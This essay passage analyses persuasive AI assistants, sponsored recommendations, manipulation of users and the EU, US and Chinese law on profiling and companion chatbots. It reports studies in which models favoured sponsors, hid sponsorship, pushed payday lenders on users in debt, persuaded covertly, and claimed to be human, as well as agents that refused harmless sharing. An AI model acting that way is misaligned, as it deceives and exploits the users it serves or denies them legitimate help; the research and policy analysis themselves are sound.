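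Users can't easily bargain for better terms, because each agrees separately. Suppose a model needs data from only one user in five to make good predictions about everyone. Once that many have agreed, a user who shares only what the service requires gains almost no privacy, since the model can still draw conclusions about her from that data. She also loses any reward for sharing more. Her only real alternative is to stop using the service. Benn and Lazar add that personalisation makes collective action harder, because people who see different things online have less shared information to organise around.

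The argument about money is the weaker part of this case. Supermarket shoppers could also get better terms if they all bargained together, but few people would say that every supermarket exploits them. Governments can also tax the profits, although Benn and Lazar note that these companies are good at avoiding tax. The argument about knowledge and power is stronger, because even with a tax, the public still wouldn't know how well the influence works or have any say in how companies use it.

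### Small effects on large populations

Suppose an assistant has 10 million users and changes the decisions of 0.5 per cent of them. Each user has a 1 in 200 chance of being affected, but the operator changes 50,000 decisions. If these are votes that move from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by 100,000.

Benn and Lazar use the term "stochastic manipulation" for influence that is unlikely to change any particular person's behaviour but predictably changes the behaviour of the group. Their main objection is that it lets a few people steer everyone else. They don't think it gravely wrongs the individuals, since each attempt is unlikely to succeed. Their main objection also applies to shopping. Amazon's Prime badge may help each customer who follows it, while their combined purchases drive competitors out of business.

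An effect this small is also hard for outsiders to detect. A trial would need about 157,000 people in each group to be likely to detect a rise from 50 to 50.5 per cent. An operator with 10 million users can run that trial in an afternoon, but a university would struggle to run it. Benn and Lazar object that the companies know how well their influence works while everyone else has to guess. This uncertainty is also harmful, because people who suspect that their fellow citizens are under someone's control have less reason to argue with them in good faith.

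The figure of 0.5 per cent is only an assumption. In the eight-week trial of a covert assistant, support for basic income moved by 1 percentage point, which would be 100,000 people out of 10 million. But the result was also compatible with no effect. Rival campaigns may also cancel each other out, though this is less likely if most people use the same assistant and its operator takes a side, because no opponent has the same access to them.

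### When the operator's interest conflicts with the user's

In law and economics, a principal is a person or organisation that someone else acts for. If an assistant advises a user while an advertiser pays its operator, the assistant has two principals, who may want different things.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as travel assistants. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend either a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The model's instructions encouraged but did not require it to favour the sponsor. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time.

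In another test, the user asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Many models mentioned the sponsored flight anyway, and the last column of the table shows how often they then failed to disclose the sponsorship.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
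| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus favoured the sponsor least often but almost never disclosed the sponsorship, while Grok 4.1 Fast did roughly the opposite. An operator therefore can't tell from one kind of behaviour whether a model serves the user or the sponsor. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights themselves, so fact-checking the replies would not have revealed the problem.

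The models' recommendations also depended on what they inferred about the user. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1 per cent of users who seemed well off and 48.6 per cent of those who seemed poor. The models used clues about a person's wealth to decide how far to put the company's interests ahead of hers, even if the result may look considerate to poorer users. Instructions to act only for the customer helped with many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 per cent of the time.

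In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time, and the OpenAI models 53.0 per cent. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, these rates fell to 1.0 per cent and zero. But the user has to ask for the table, and may not know she needs it. In a test where the sponsors were payday lenders and the user was in financial trouble, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 conversations. Maier and colleagues don't expect price comparison to solve that problem.

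They also found that small technical choices can greatly change the results. An early version of their test put the rate of undisclosed sponsorship at 3 per cent, far below the original figure, because the model that judged the replies also received the assistant's private reasoning, which contained the word "sponsoring". The exact percentages in the table are therefore less reliable than the general finding that most of these models favoured the sponsor.

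### What happens when people do the choosing

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American readers to choose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five recent models. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time.

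Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. The detection score is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
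| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference unless the researchers told the model to persuade. The labels and warning did not clearly reduce the persuading chatbot's influence, since the drop from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that a label identifies the sponsored book but doesn't help people see how the chatbot is arguing for it. The persuading chatbots also made the other books sound less appealing by adding warnings about them or describing them flatly. People chose sponsored books more often when the chatbot did this, but the link may not be causal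 because the chatbot picked its own tactics.

Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and about a third kept the book whichever system they had used. After the researchers revealed the steering, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuading chatbot. This suggests that most people didn't feel cheated. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. In the flight tests, following the sponsored recommendation would typically have cost the traveller about $750. A book is also a small purchase, and participants weren't allowed to look the books up elsewhere.

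An assistant can also favour a sponsor through the questions it chooses to ask before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this with simulated shoppers. Suppose a company that makes quiet but expensive heat pumps pays the operator of the household agent. The agent could ask the resident whether noise bothers her and never ask about her budget. She answers truthfully, and the agent recommends the pump that best fits her answers. An inspector who only compared the recommendation with her answers would find nothing wrong.

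### The intention economy

The conflict worsens if operators can sell access to what people are planning to do. Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge call this market the "intention economy" in a December 2024 paper, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025). In today's attention economy, an advertiser buys a moment of someone's attention, for example through an instant online auction or by booking a billboard for next month. In an intention economy, advertisers would bid to influence a decision a person has only begun to make.

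In one of Chaudhary and Penn's examples, an assistant reminds a user that she has felt overworked and offers to book a film they had discussed. The offer results from an advertiser's bid, and the assistant words it to suit her vocabulary, politics and liking for flattery. Chaudhary and Penn think the same method could steer someone towards a hotel or a political candidate. According to the University of Cambridge, Chaudhary expects lasting intentions to be especially profitable. The resident's intention to visit her mother regularly is one example, and an airline would probably pay to be the first suggestion each time.

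This market wouldn't require the operator to hand over anyone's data. An airline could pay to reach people who are about to book a trip without learning who they are, just as advertisers on ChatGPT receive only totals. The airline wouldn't see a user's conversations, but it would still be paying to influence her at a moment those conversations had revealed.

Chaudhary and Penn call the intention economy "more aspiration than reality". SciTechDaily's *AI Could Predict and Sell Your Desires Before You Know Them* (2025) lists the early signs they found. In 2023 OpenAI publicly asked for data that "expresses human intention", and in 2024 Apple gave app developers tools for predicting what a user might do next. These are weak evidence of a market in intentions, because any useful assistant has to work out what its user wants. Conversable Economist only partly accepts that the idea is new, pointing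 out that in 1957 Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* described how businesses and politicians manipulate people's desires.

### A duty of loyalty

One remedy is to treat operators more like doctors and lawyers, who must put their patients' and clients' interests first. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin proposes this for companies that collect personal data, because people depend on digital companies and are vulnerable to them (abstract reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Fiduciaries*, 2020). He defines an "information fiduciary" as a person or business that has "taken on special duties" regarding information obtained through its relationship with someone (quoted in Haupt's *Platforms as Trustees*, 2020).

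*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies the duty of loyalty to the developers of AI assistants. Under this duty, a conflict of interest is a breach even if it does no harm. Suppose a developer profits when users stay longer, and its assistant starts to flatter them. Correcting the flattery would improve the replies, but the developer would still profit from longer conversations and would face the same conflict in its next design decision. A loyalty rule therefore covers more than a test for manipulative messages, which can only detect tactics after an agent has learned them.

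Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, fear that the idea would make people complacent about the structural power of online platforms. Their summary of the argument, *Symposium*, mainly uses the example of Facebook. The company's directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests will often conflict with those of users. Balkin doesn't propose to abolish behavioural advertising, so advertisers would remain the company's only paying customers. Khan and Pozen also argue that Facebook is unlike a doctor because it provides access to a network, not expert advice, and doesn't need much personal data to do so. They trace many of the harms to the company's business model and market dominance, which a duty of loyalty would leave in place.

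Some of these objections are weaker for a personal assistant than for a social network. An assistant gives individual advice and often needs personal facts to do it well, so the comparison with a doctor is closer. But the objection about divided loyalties is just as strong. A doctor who took a fee from a drug company for each prescription would have a conflict of interest even if she sincerely promised to be loyal. For an assistant, a duty of loyalty would be effective only if it stopped operators from taking payments that depend on what the assistant recommends.

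A city that runs a household agent has no shareholders, but it has a climate target. That target fits the resident's interests on heating, where saving energy also saves her money, but it could conflict with them on flights. Under a strict duty of loyalty, the city couldn't use her profile to press her to fly less unless she had agreed to that.

### Agents that serve only the user

Another remedy is to give people agents of their own. The resident's agent could deal with the city's energy service, compare offers and share only the information each provider needs. Koralus favours this kind of decentralisation. He argues that people will need AI to cope with a growing number of complicated choices, but that a central system framing those choices for everyone could lead to "soft totalitarianism". He wants agents that ask people questions and help them think, so that they keep making their own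 judgements and learning from the results.

Paying for an agent doesn't guarantee its loyalty, because the services it deals with can also pressure it. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested 17 open-weight models acting for invented users on platforms with different aims. The platforms' requests for data and the users' own consent rules caused more trouble than biased rankings. A simple agent that followed fixed rules did better than the models, and giving the models a checklist or a firewall closed only a small part of the gap. The most faithful models were also the least intrusive, so an agent can be loyal without constantly asking the user for permission.

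Protecting a user can also make an agent less useful to her. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 leading models that acted for one person while dealing with others. Some refused to share information even when sharing would have been fine. Instructions about loyalty reduced Claude Sonnet's rate of harm to 19.4 per cent, but neither instructions nor further training removed the trade-off between leaking information and refusing too often. *Loyal Agents* (2026) provides 10,298 test cases for this kind of work. Some concern facts that the other side could exploit, such as the highest price a buyer would pay, and others concern outside parties who try to sway the agent's advice.

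User-side agents could also concentrate power again. Benn and Lazar warn about this in the case of large platforms that offer to manage people's privacy choices. Such a platform can limit what everyone else learns about a user while keeping practically unlimited access itself. If a resident used one agent for her energy, shopping, travel and health, a single profile would cover all of them. She would be safer if she could move that profile to another provider or keep it on her own device.

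### Collective control of profiles

A public vote could settle questions that individual consent can't, such as whether anyone may infer depression from heating records. Benn and Lazar favour such collective decisions, but they describe an impasse because they see no good institution to put in charge. They think giving governments the same access as technology companies would be even worse, because governments already have so much power over people, and that breaking up the companies could start a race to the bottom in which each competitor uses whatever methods work.

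The warning about governments applies to the household agent, since the city would both set the climate target and hold the profiles. The city could separate these roles by having an independent body hold the data, release to the agent only what an approved purpose requires, and publish the results of every trial. The city would then need someone else's agreement before using the profiles for a new purpose. This wouldn't resolve the whole impasse, because the body would also need a mandate and oversight.

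Regulators could take some steps without a new institution. Salvi and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to keep recommendations separate from commercial goals, have outsiders audit the instructions given to models, or restrict which persuasive techniques a shopping agent may use. An audit could also give the public some of the knowledge that Benn and Lazar say only the companies have.

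### Reasons to worry less

Sceptics can point out that the experiments tested something the largest companies say they don't do. ChatGPT shows advertisements below its replies, and *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) finds that advertisements in AI assistants are generally clearly labelled. This is closer to the book chatbot that only showed sponsored titles first, which had little effect, than to the one that argued for them. But advertising has spread quickly. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended it to 31 European markets in August, and that advertisements appeared in 10 to 14 per cent of sessions where people asked for product recommendations.

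Competition may also restrain operators. Anthropic promises to keep Claude free of advertisements and not to let advertisers influence its answers. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) predicts that users will prefer assistants without advertisements. The eight-week trial suggested that a company may lose users if it steers them.

But people will only leave an assistant for steering them if they notice it. In the book experiment, 22.3 per cent of those who talked to the openly persuading chatbot reported any bias, and people in every chatbot group were more satisfied than those who used the search page. Switching also becomes harder as an assistant learns more about its user, because a new one starts from nothing unless she can transfer her profile. And some competition rewards the wrong behaviour, as when models trained to win over an audience became slightly less honest.

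The sceptics' best argument is that the effects on individuals are weak. Even Benn and Lazar accept that online advertising rarely changes what an individual does, and that people are harder to sway when more is at stake. They add that technology companies may dominate advertising mainly because so many people visit their sites, whether or not targeting works. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* cites two reviews that found AI about as persuasive as humans. More recent experiments found larger advantages for AI, but most of that advantage came from the information the AI supplied, and profiles added little.

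If so, a company can have the power that worries Benn and Lazar without detailed profiles. It needs millions of users who ask its assistant for advice and can't tell when someone else has paid for the answer. Restricting profiles would protect those users' privacy, but the assistant could still recommend the sponsor's flight.

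## What the law forbids and allows

European law regulates profiling and influence separately. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what an operator may collect and infer about a person, while the AI Act and consumer law limit how the operator may try to influence that person. These laws lead to different results for the household agent, the retailer's agent that writes "Two left" at eleven at night, and a companion app that pleads with users who try to leave.

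### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, including manipulative and deceptive techniques (Article 5(1)(a)) and the exploitation of vulnerable people (Article 5(1)(b)). These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without repealing either ban. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes that the amendment added two more bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They target sexually explicit deepfakes and don't affect persuasive agents.

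The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, which are not binding, divide the ban on manipulation into four conditions. All four must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The technique aims to distort a person's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise would not have.
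4. This causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition is broad. One of the Commission's examples is a system that uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages. The condition doesn't require anyone to have intended the manipulation, since a system can learn such techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback. A technique can also count if the person notices it but can't resist it. Under this reading of the Act, an announced message can be manipulative, though philosophers disagree about whether that is possible.

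For the third condition, the Commission expects a substantial effect on behaviour. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, but when a message is highly personalised they may consider the particular person instead. This matters for the late message, because a remark about a worried mother might not sway the average resident. Authorities only have to show that the distortion is likely, not that it has already happened.

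Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To judge whether it is significant, authorities consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, how it builds up over time, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

Unlike the ban on manipulation, the ban on exploiting vulnerability can apply even if the person's ability to decide isn't impaired. But the vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Heavy debt or temporary unemployment can qualify, but loneliness doesn't. Exploiting loneliness may still breach the ban on manipulation. The Commission also excludes targeting based on broad facts such as how much someone travels. The ban on exploiting vulnerability therefore doesn't cover the resident's tiredness and guilt. The assistants that promoted payday lenders to users in financial trouble come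 much closer to breaching it, since one of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that advertises predatory loans to desperate people in poor postcodes.

The table applies the ban on manipulation to the three agents.

| Condition | Household agent's late message | Retailer's "Two left" | Companion app's pleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably, since it uses her tiredness and guilt | Yes if the claim is false, doubtful if it is true | Probably |
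| Material distortion | Possible | Possible | Likely for a user who depends on the app |
| Significant harm | No, if she only changes a flight to a train | Rarely, for an ordinary purchase | Possible, if dependence damages her health |
| Banned? | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes, if that harm is reasonably likely |

The companion app is the most exposed to the ban. The Commission describes an app that imitates human emotion, makes users dependent on it and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. It also describes a well-being chatbot that pushes users to exercise without rest or water, which closely resembles the fitness assistant that Gabriel and colleagues imagined. The ban would apply even if the provider did not intend the harm, as long as it could have foreseen it and did not take proper precautions.

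If the household agent pressed a frail man of 85 to turn his heating down in January and he fell ill, both bans might apply.

A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so a city might pay nothing. Residents could still complain to the national authority that enforces the Act.

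### Data-protection law and the profile

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as her health, interests, finances or behaviour. Profiling is legal if the operator has a valid legal basis and tells people what it is for. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a separate package. Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* still described the package as a proposal on 23 November 2026.

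An operator that collected data for one purpose may use it for another only if the purposes are compatible, the person consents or a law allows it. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are linked, where the data came from, how sensitive it is and how the new use would affect the person. The household agent could probably use recipe requests to suggest a low-carbon dinner. Using them to work out when the resident is exhausted and write to her then would be much harder to justify.

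Article 9 of the GDPR gives stronger protection to special categories of data, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. An operator usually needs explicit consent to use them. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these categories to include some inferred traits. In 2022 it ruled that publishing the name of someone's partner can reveal sexual orientation and so falls under Article 9. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, it added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data.

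An entry reading "probably depressed" therefore very likely needs explicit consent, even if the guess is wrong. This partly answers Wachter and Mittelstadt's complaint that European law gives people little control over conclusions drawn about them. It is unclear whether heating records count as health data before anyone has drawn the conclusion. If they did, almost every record would be sensitive. Benn and Lazar found this difficulty with giving people control over any fact that predicts something private. Guilt and tiredness are not special categories in themselves, although chronic exhaustion might be health data.

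Consent is a weak legal basis for some operators. People must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. According to the GDPR's preamble, consent given to a public authority is often not free because the two sides are so unequal. That is a problem for the city even if it doesn't make a cheaper tariff depend on using the agent. In the Meta case, the court also required that users be able to refuse processing the service doesn't need and still use the service, although the company may charge an appropriate fee for a version without that processing.

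The way to stop the profiling depends on the legal basis.

| Agent | Likely legal basis | How a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Household agent | Consent, or a public task set out in law | Withdraw consent, or object. The city must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds |
| Retailer's agent | Consent or the shop's legitimate interests | Object to direct marketing. The shop must stop, including any profiling for it |
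| Companion app | A contract for the conversation itself, and explicit consent for health or sexuality | Withdraw consent or close the account |

The retailer's customer has the strongest right, because the shop can't overrule her objection. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly significant effects, so it doesn't cover most of a persuasive agent's decisions.

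Regulators have used the GDPR against both profiling and chatbots. In October 2024 the Irish regulator fined LinkedIn €310 million for analysing members' behaviour and targeting advertisements without a valid legal basis. In 2025 the Italian regulator fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million, partly because it had no proper legal basis for processing users' data and no effective age check. Neither regulator had to decide whether anyone had been manipulated, which makes the GDPR easier to enforce against a persuasive agent than Article 5 of the AI Act. But an operator could fix such violations without changing how it influences people.

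### Deceptive design and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Services Act adds rules for online platforms, meaning services that spread users' content to the public. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains three of them. Platforms may not use interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, target advertisements through profiling that uses special categories of data, or show minors advertisements based on any profiling.

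These rules don't apply to most persuasive agents. A private conversation with an assistant doesn't spread anything to the public, and a shop that sells only its own goods isn't a platform. A companion app where users publish characters for others might be a platform. The rule on interfaces also excludes practices that consumer law or the GDPR already covers.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is a greater legal risk for the retailer. Authorities can act against a practice that is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision she would not otherwise have made, and they don't have to prove significant harm. A false "Two left" message is illegal under this directive even if the customer only buys a pair of socks.

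On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. Parliament and the national governments have not taken positions on it, so it is not yet law. The proposal would ban manipulative interfaces for every trader, on or off a platform. It would also let the Commission itself fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases.

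The proposal lists ten manipulative designs that would always be illegal. They include repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. This seems to describe a companion app that responds to a goodbye by pressing the user to stay, although a court would have to decide whether a sentence in a chat counts as interface design. The proposal also clarifies that continuing to use a service is a commercial decision, according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. An app could therefore break the law by keeping someone talking, even if it sold her nothing.

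The proposal mostly requires an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, including some interactions with AI. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, compares the result to cookie banners. In the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of the people who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure may not reflect the wider public.

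The proposal also extends the definition of vulnerable consumers beyond fixed groups to anyone facing a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from someone's circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that exhaustion or loneliness can change how a person responds to commercial pressure, but a single evening of either would probably not be grave enough to qualify. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerability, but the proposal doesn't contain one.

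Two further articles cover software that makes contracts for consumers. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a user would have to choose whether to approve every contract, only certain kinds or none. A duty to inform the user is meant to keep the software from becoming a "double agent" for somebody else. But in the book experiment, labels and a warning did not clearly reduce a persuading chatbot's influence, so disclosure may do little about sponsored recommendations.

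The household agent might fall outside all of these rules, because consumer law covers traders and a city that only gives advice is probably not one. A city-owned energy company would be a trader.

### A European proposal on dependence and memory

A second proposal, the EU KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, deals with chatbots that minors can use. According to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would cover general chatbots as well as companion apps.

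The proposal would also bar chatbots, by default, from reusing what a minor said in earlier conversations. This would directly restrict the user profile, which most of the other rules allow if the operator has a legal basis. Roeingh notes that without any memory of earlier conversations, a chatbot could miss that a child had mentioned suicide the night before, so the proposal makes an exception for safety. But someone would have to check that operators use the conversations they keep under this exception only for safety.

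Roeingh also points out that the proposal doesn't expressly cover how companies train their models. A provider could remove a pleading goodbye from the model's instructions and then train the model with a reward that brings it back.

### How much of the 2020 gap has closed

In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a voice assistant that phoned restaurants and hairdressers and sounded human, even saying "hmmm". Kuss and Leenes (2020), in *The Ghost in the Machine*, used Duplex to examine agents that adapt to people's emotions. They concluded that European privacy law gave some protection against manipulation by such agents, but that regulation had not yet recognised the main problems. They also added two methods to Fogg's list of ways computers persuade people: using information the system has about a person or their situation, and using the associations of a familiar voice.

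The EU has since addressed most of the problem of AI voices in law, but chatbots don't always seem to comply. The AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, and the European Commission classes the use of a chatbot to imitate a relative's voice in a scam as a deceptive technique. In November 2026, Phillips, writing in *The Ticker Tape*, asked several companion chatbots whether they were human, and one on the app Nastia replied "yes, I'm human". If the app displays a notice elsewhere saying that the chatbot is AI, the reply contradicted it.

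Kuss and Leenes also asked what an agent should be allowed to conclude from someone's voice. The AI Act classes systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as voice or heart rate, as high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the detailed duties for high-risk systems will not apply until 2027 or 2028. An agent that detects anxiety in typed messages is outside this category, because text isn't biometric data.

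The law's largest remaining gap is in regulating the use of personal knowledge to persuade people. The AI Act bans this only when significant harm is likely, and the Digital Fairness Act would mostly apply to sellers.

### The United States

The main federal law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury.

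A false "Two left" notice is deceptive, and an assistant that hides a sponsor's payment may be too. The companion app's pleading with its user is harder to challenge legally, because it may contain no false claim about the product and the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) policy is not to ordinarily treat purely emotional harm as substantial injury. A law about commerce doesn't obviously apply to a city that offers free advice.

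In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.ai, to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots, how they test them for harm and what they do with personal information from conversations. The inquiry did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. That month, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The agency can therefore act against manipulative design when it can show that people lost money.

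California's privacy law explicitly treats inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, "psychological trends" or behaviour. Residents can ask to see these inferences. Consent doesn't count under the law if a business obtained it through a design that impairs people's choice. The law applies to larger businesses, so it covers many retailers but not city governments. From January 2027, California will add duties for automated decisions on things like jobs, loans and housing, but these exclude advertising.

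California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that the companion is artificial wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Legislators removed a provision in an earlier draft that would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals to keep people engaged. The final law addresses crises and deception about what the companion is, but does little to limit ordinary pressure to keep chatting. Injured users can sue. New York has required a similar notice and suicide procedure since November 2025.

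Courts have not resolved whether companies can be liable for manipulation by their chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue most of her claims against Character.ai's owner over her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case.

States are now suing too. Phillips reports that Kentucky's attorney general accused Character.ai of subjecting residents to an "uncontrolled experiment" without safety measures, and that California made a similar allegation when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Both states describe what a learning agent does with every message as an experiment. If courts agree, it could matter a great deal to operators that never asked for consent to experiments.

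Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection in mid-October 2026. Phillips warns that its records of users' conversations, some of them with children, could be sold or licensed. Secrets that a person entrusted to one company may then become an asset for its creditors.

### China

China has rules specifically for AI that behaves like a person. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports that five government departments issued them and that they took effect on 15 July 2026. They followed concern about emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, especially among children and older people. China's earlier rules on AI content had barely addressed these problems.

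Providers must assess the safety of a service and report to the provincial regulator before launching it. They must do so again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The rules also limit how models may behave and make providers liable if they don't comply, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

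The draft rules that regulators published in December 2025 directly prohibited conduct that European law addresses through the harm it causes. They barred services from inducing unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation or "emotional traps", and from making users' dependence a design goal. A companion app that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye would have been an obvious target. The rules concern services that offer emotional interaction, so they would probably affect the retailer or the household agent only if its software also acted as a friend.

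The reporting thresholds have an advantage over a ban that authorities enforce after someone complains, because a regulator examines the service before it reaches most of its users and again when it is large enough for small effects to matter. But the government that receives these reports also controls political speech, and national security is among the rules' aims. Benn and Lazar's warning about giving governments more power over automated influence applies here.

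### The dispute over significant harm

Critics of the AI Act's harm threshold argue that it misses influence that is frequent but small each time. Roeingh describes an AI companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them, and encourages them to come back. No single message looks harmful, but over months the child may come to rely on the companion instead of other people.

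The guidelines partly address this. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up and counts cumulative effects, so an authority may judge months of messages together without having to find one that did the damage.

They don't answer the objection about harm spread over many people. The Commission considers the number of people affected, but it also expects the effect on each individual to be significant. Suppose a shopping agent manipulates 10 million customers into wasting €5 each, and a fraudulent chatbot takes €50,000 from each of 1,000 people. Both cost people €50 million in total, but only the second clearly meets the threshold. The stochastic manipulation that Benn and Lazar describe falls below the threshold for the same reason.

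Defenders reply that a lower threshold would endanger ordinary advertising, since every successful advertisement leads someone to buy something they otherwise wouldn't have. The Act's preamble supports them. Under *Recital 29*, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The Commission also reads the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. Another worry is that operators may be unable to tell in advance when attachment becomes dependence, and therefore whether they are breaking the law. Industry groups already object to the number of rules, and *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) makes that complaint about the new proposal.

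If the EU removed the harm condition, the ban still wouldn't cover most advertising. An authority would have to show that a technique was manipulative or deceptive and that it appreciably impaired someone's decision, and most advertisements do neither. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has applied without a test of significant harm for nearly two decades, and advertising has continued. In the United States, FTC policy since 1980 has allowed a small harm to a large number of people to count as substantial injury.

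The argument about penalties is better, because it is reasonable to reserve a ban with fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover for serious harm and to deal with smaller harms through consumer law, where the remedies are milder. This division works fairly well for the retailer. It would also work for the companion app if the Digital Fairness Act passed in roughly its present form.

Rules on commercial practices don't cover influence that sells nothing. An EU regulation that has applied since October 2025 covers one such kind, political advertising. Online campaigns may use personal data to target people only with their explicit, separate consent, and may not profile them with special categories of data. No comparable rule covers a city that wants its residents to fly less. The city's late message to a resident about a worried mother is probably not a commercial practice, and a changed train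 booking is not significant harm. The resident would have to rely on the GDPR, under which she could challenge the use of her conversations to find out when she is tired. She would have little to challenge if the city sent the same message to everyone at eleven at night.
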